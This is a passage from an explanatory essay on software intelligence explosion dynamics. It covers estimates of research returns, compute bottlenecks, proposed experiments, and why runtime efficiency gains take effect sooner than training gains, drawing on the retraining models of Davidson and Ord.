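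A modeller who assumes that research effort has higher or lower returns for runtime efficiency than for training efficiency is currently guessing, because the evidence from older software doesn't settle the question. The three runtime estimates are 0.83, 1.08 and 3.54, which fall on both sides of the central estimates for AI training, about 1.2 to 1.9. Chess programs and logic puzzle solvers are also very different from language models, whose developers can use techniques like distillation that have no obvious equivalent in a puzzle solver.

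### Counting the wrong researchers

The number of authors in a field is a poor measure of the effort behind its progress. For example, a count of language researchers leaves out the computer vision researchers whose work contributed a lot to residual connections, which let information skip over parts of a network and are used in language models. Counting only a company's staff leaves out academic researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly. Including them would reduce the growth rate of effort and raise r. But academics may contribute disproportionately little to frontier models, because their methods may not work with very large amounts of compute.

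Counting everyone in nearby fields has the opposite problem of including much work unrelated to language models. Chan and colleagues explain that leaving people out doesn't distort the estimated growth rate if their numbers grow as fast as everyone else's. But new fields grow quickly from a small base, so a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest using research spending instead, adjusted for changes in the prices of labour and compute. That would put all the inputs on one scale, but nobody has a suitable price index for AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages don't.

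Even with a good count of research effort, it can be hard to show that the effort caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues examined 66 years of data on US productivity and the number of researchers. The two rose together so closely that the data contained only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. They did find evidence of an effect for chess, but they warn that developers may do more work when a project looks promising. Progress would then also lead to more effort, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

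### Compute that grew alongside staff

AI companies were buying more chips throughout the period these estimates cover. Suppose staff and experiment compute both double, and efficiency doubles as a result. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives an r of 1. But if half of the improvement came from the extra chips, r for labour is only 0.5, which is the relevant value when AI adds researchers to a fixed cluster.

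Ho and Whitfill's weights give a larger correction. If labour has a third of the weight in research and compute stays fixed, r falls to a third of its measured value. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and even the top of its interval falls to 1.07. The estimates for image recognition and reinforcement learning drop to about 0.4.

The weights come mainly from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which listed about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Compute makes up 59% of that total, or about 75% in a broader calculation that includes equity pay. But Denain and Wu put OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year at about $5 billion, which suggests that compute's share may have been even higher.

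This correction assumes that labour can partly replace compute and that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. The correction would be smaller if better software did reduce it, and larger if labour is a poor substitute for compute, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't rule out. The correction may also be too large for runtime research, where many tests need little compute, but nobody has measured the weights for that work separately.

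### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Some measured progress may come from larger training runs rather than more research, because certain methods save more compute as runs grow. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research at the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. A developer with fixed hardware would then miss some of the savings from existing methods and have trouble discovering new ones.

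In its newsletter review, Epoch AI discusses this alongside an error in the other direction. The language-model estimate assumes that training efficiency grows threefold a year, but the review's best guess is tenfold. The review suggests that this correction would raise r several-fold. In the simple ratio, the increase is a little over twofold:

ln 10 / ln 3 = about 2.1

This would raise the estimate of r from 1.89 to about 4. However, the tenfold rate may apply only to recent years, in which case dividing it by the growth of research effort in earlier years would overstate r.

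The reviewer concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, because some gains depend on larger training runs. He didn't think this compute bottleneck was strong enough to rule out an explosion. His argument applies less well to progress from better training data, which may not depend on the size of the training run in the same way.

### Experiments that could improve the estimates

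Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025 that researchers had already learned most of what they could from existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. They proposed training models with old and new algorithms on old and new data to find out how much progress comes from the data. They also proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many improvements they find, which would show how much a fixed cluster slows research. Finally, they suggested testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

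They acknowledged that these experiments wouldn't settle every question. A test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

Gundlach and colleagues published scaling experiments of this last kind in the same month, but their estimate of the gains from better data came from earlier work. METR's NanoGPT test is also relevant, though it covered only one small training task.

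Random allocation of staff and compute was still only a proposal in September 2026. That month, Cunningham and colleagues suggested using AI agents instead of human staff to make it cheaper.

None of these proposals measures returns to runtime research separately, but a developer could adapt them. It could give teams of different sizes the same finished model and chips, then measure how much each team reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Comparing the teams would give an estimate of λ. Repeating the test with each improved version would show how quickly further savings get harder to find, which is β. The developer wouldn't need a frontier training run, but a test lasting a few weeks might miss ideas that take years to develop.

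## Why runtime gains take effect sooner than training gains

Even if runtime efficiency and training efficiency took the same research effort to double, runtime gains would help a developer's researchers sooner. Engineers can install faster code for running a model as soon as they have tested it, and the same chips can then run more copies. A better training method helps only after the developer has trained a new model with it, and Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. They count slow processes like this among four frictions that work against an intelligence explosion, but they know of no direct evidence on how much such processes would limit progress.

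Many improvements fall between these two cases:

| Improvement | What the developer must do before it helps |
|---|---|
| Faster code, caching, better scaffolding | Test it and install it |
| Quantization, pruning | Convert the existing model and check its quality |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Train the existing model further |
| Distillation | Train a smaller model to imitate the existing one |
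| New architecture or main training method | Train a new model from scratch |

The last row includes some runtime gains. If a new architecture lets a model half the size do the same work, the number of copies doubles, but only after the smaller model has been trained.

The gains that take effect soonest can still be large. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%. The software developer Simon Willison reported that the new price was "for the very same model", and an OpenAI employee credited engineers' optimization work. If the whole cut came from lower computing needs, the same chips could run five times as many copies, but some of it may have come out of OpenAI's profit margin.

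AI now does some of this work. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimizations to its models and the systems that run them. According to a Chinese news report, *GPT-5.6自己优化自己实锤了，新的左脚踩右脚已经出现* (henry, 2026), GPT-5.6 rewrote some of the low-level code it runs on and found better ways to distribute requests between machines. It also ran hundreds of experiments on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the large one checks it. These changes cut the cost of serving users by 20%. People still set the goals and decided which code to use. A 20% saving lets the same chips run 25% more copies, which is about a third of a doubling.

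### Two doublings of each kind

Suppose the hypothetical developer has 1,000 copies doing research, and a second cluster that it uses only for three-month training runs. The copies need one month to find an improvement that doubles either training or runtime efficiency, and the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. For simplicity, assume that doubling training efficiency gives the developer a model whose 1,000 copies do as much research as 2,000 copies of the old one.

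| Event | Runtime gains | Training gains |
|---|---|---|
| Copies find the first improvement | Month 1 | Month 1 |
| The workforce doubles | Month 1 | Month 4 |
| The larger workforce finds the second improvement | Month 1.75 | Month 4.75 |
| The workforce doubles again | Month 1.75 | Month 7.75 |

Both developers end up with the equivalent of 4,000 copies, but the one with training gains gets there six months later because it has to wait for two training runs.

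The developer could save time by letting the old copies keep working during the first run. They would find the second improvement by month 2.5, and the developer could use it in a run from month 4 to month 7. The developer could get the better model even sooner, at month 5.5, by delaying the first run until month 2.5 and including both improvements. But in both plans the original 1,000 copies do all the research, so the first improvement doesn't help find the second.

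### Using efficiency gains to shorten training

Tom Davidson examined this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He divides each round of progress into improving the software and then retraining the AI, and assumes that these steps happen one after the other, although in practice they overlap. For the cycle to run twice as fast, both steps have to take half as long.

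The developer can use one doubling of training efficiency to halve the training time. Davidson roughly estimates that doubling the pace of progress then takes six software doublings instead of five. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer.

Retraining has a similar effect on calendar time. If the first doubling of software takes a month and the pattern continues forever, the simple equations reach infinity after 7.7 months without retraining and 9.2 months with it. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling of software doubles the pace, retraining raises the number of doublings needed to two, and the time to infinity increases from 2 months to 3.4. Retraining therefore causes a proportionally larger delay in more extreme scenarios.

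The estimate of five doublings assumes high returns to research, with r at roughly 2.5. At Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, software has to double about 20 times before the pace doubles, so one extra doubling adds only 5%.

All this assumes the developer can keep shortening its training runs. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't split training across enough chips to finish sooner.

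### If training still takes months at full automation

Davidson also built two spreadsheet models of what happens after full automation. In one, every software improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, the developer uses half its compute for research and half to keep training its AI, starting from a model that took 100 days to train.

In the second spreadsheet, better methods help only new training. After 60 days, each unit of training compute is four times as effective as at the start, but the model's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold, because most of it still comes from the original 100 days.

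The table shows how many months each spreadsheet takes to reach infinity. (In reality, progress would hit a limit first.)

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Immediate gains | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs become much shorter before full automation, or gains from runtime efficiency and post-training are large. The bottom row is an exception, but it also assumes that software initially doubles in about two weeks.

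The slowdown is much bigger than 20% because the spreadsheet starts with software progress already ten times faster than in 2025 but training runs still as long as they were then, whereas the earlier calculation assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. Part of the difference may also come from how the spreadsheets divide compute. The retraining version gives research only half as much compute, so by Davidson's description cumulative research takes about 60 days to double instead of 30. This alone could explain most of the twofold slowdown for a 30-day first run.

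Davidson's retraining analysis leaves out runtime gains and other improvements to a finished model. He considers the spreadsheet with immediate gains appropriate for quantization, better prompting and better tool use. Each spreadsheet therefore roughly describes one channel. In the second row of the table, the result is 5 months with immediate gains and 16 months with retraining. A real developer would have both kinds of gain at once, and neither spreadsheet combines them.

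### How long a training run should be

Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for frontier language models grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020, based on 38 models. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months don't make sense, because a developer that started later could use better methods and chips.

A short calculation gives this limit. Suppose a run has to finish by a fixed date and uses only the methods and chips available when it starts. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length T produces a model with effective compute proportional to:

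T × e^(−gT)

A training run that must finish by a fixed date gets the most effective compute when its length is 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which makes g about 1.4 a year and the longest sensible run about 8.6 months. If software efficiency doubled every month on fixed hardware, the longest sensible run would fall to about six weeks.

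By this formula, the best length for a training run halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. Davidson assumes developers will shorten their runs in this way, and they would have a reason to do so without being forced. But if full automation arrives suddenly, the developer may already be months into a long run.

### Retraining in Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Davidson and Houlden add the same trade-off to their simulations of progress after full automation. Let x be the number of times the pace of progress doubles when software doubles once. In the retraining variant, they replace x with:

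x / (1 + |x|)

If x is 1/5, it becomes 1/6, which is the same change as going from five doublings to six. The sign of x never changes, so progress that would have accelerated still accelerates, and the condition for an explosion stays the same.

The variant barely changes their forecasts:

| Amount of AI progress | Time allowed | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 1 year | 56% | 57% |
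| At least 10 years' worth | 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years' worth | 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 4 months | 12% | 14% |

Retraining slightly raises some of the chances because the formula also makes progress slow down more gradually. When x is negative, the developer can let training runs get longer again and make better models with the efficiency it no longer needs for speed. Differences of a point or two may also be random variation between simulations.

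Davidson and Houlden assume that their estimate of the initial speed of progress already accounts for training time. The variant tests only how retraining changes the pace afterwards, so it doesn't contradict the much longer delays in the spreadsheets, where a long first training run directly holds back progress.

### How the time between rounds shapes growth

The standard equation for software progress treats feedback as continuous, with each tiny improvement immediately helping to find the next. Ord instead models feedback as a series of rounds. He calls the length of each round the "generation time", by analogy with the spread of disease, where the term means the time between one infection and the infections it causes.

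Generation time is different from doubling time. A developer that improves its software twofold every month and one that improves it eightfold every three months both have a doubling time of one month. But the second developer's AI researchers work with the old software for three months before they benefit from the improvement, so its generation time is three times as long.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows by A² in each three-month round. It reaches 2 after three months, 6 after six, 42 after nine and 1,806 after a year. In the corresponding continuous equation, A reaches infinity after three months. Growth in rounds is still faster than exponential, but A can't reach infinity in a finite time if rounds have a minimum length.

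Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the total improvement has no limit and the rounds shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a limited period. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they all fit into 30 months. If the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, their total time has no limit. Growth then can't reach infinity in finite time, even if the gains per round are large and growing.

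The result suggests where acceleration might stop in practice. Suppose setting up, running and testing a new model always takes at least a week. A three-month run could then be halved at most three times. After that, progress could speed up only if each run produced a larger gain. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while rounds get shorter, turn into very fast exponential growth once they can't, and finally slow as AI approaches its limits.

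He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Someone who knew only how fast efficiency was doubling couldn't tell whether developers were getting larger gains from each round or completing rounds more often.

### How far a finished model can improve

A developer can test and install some runtime gains within hours. Ord argues, however, that such short improvement cycles would probably run out of gains quickly if the model itself stayed the same. For example, a model that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffolding might find some improvements, but they would affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

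Quantization has a limit. If a model stores each number in 16 bits, a developer can halve that at most four times before reaching a single bit, and quality would probably suffer well before then. The chip's capacity also limits the gains from faster code.

The price data don't show how much further a finished model can improve. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms make a fixed level of performance about three times cheaper each year, but they compared newer models with older ones. An unknown share of that gain required a training run, so developers may not be able to achieve the whole threefold gain on a model they already have.

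Chan and colleagues suggest that repeatedly post-training the same model could partly avoid the wait for a new one, though they find it unclear how far this could go. Davidson thinks large enough gains from post-training and runtime efficiency could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. The disagreement with Ord is mostly about how many doublings are available before a developer needs a new model, which nobody has measured.

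Suppose engineers can double the runtime efficiency of each new model three times before they run out of ideas. The developer can soon run eight times as many copies, which in Davidson and Houlden's main model makes software progress about 1.9 times faster. The extra copies can also look for better training methods, which should improve the next model. But after the third doubling, the engineers can't make further runtime gains until the developer finishes training a new model.
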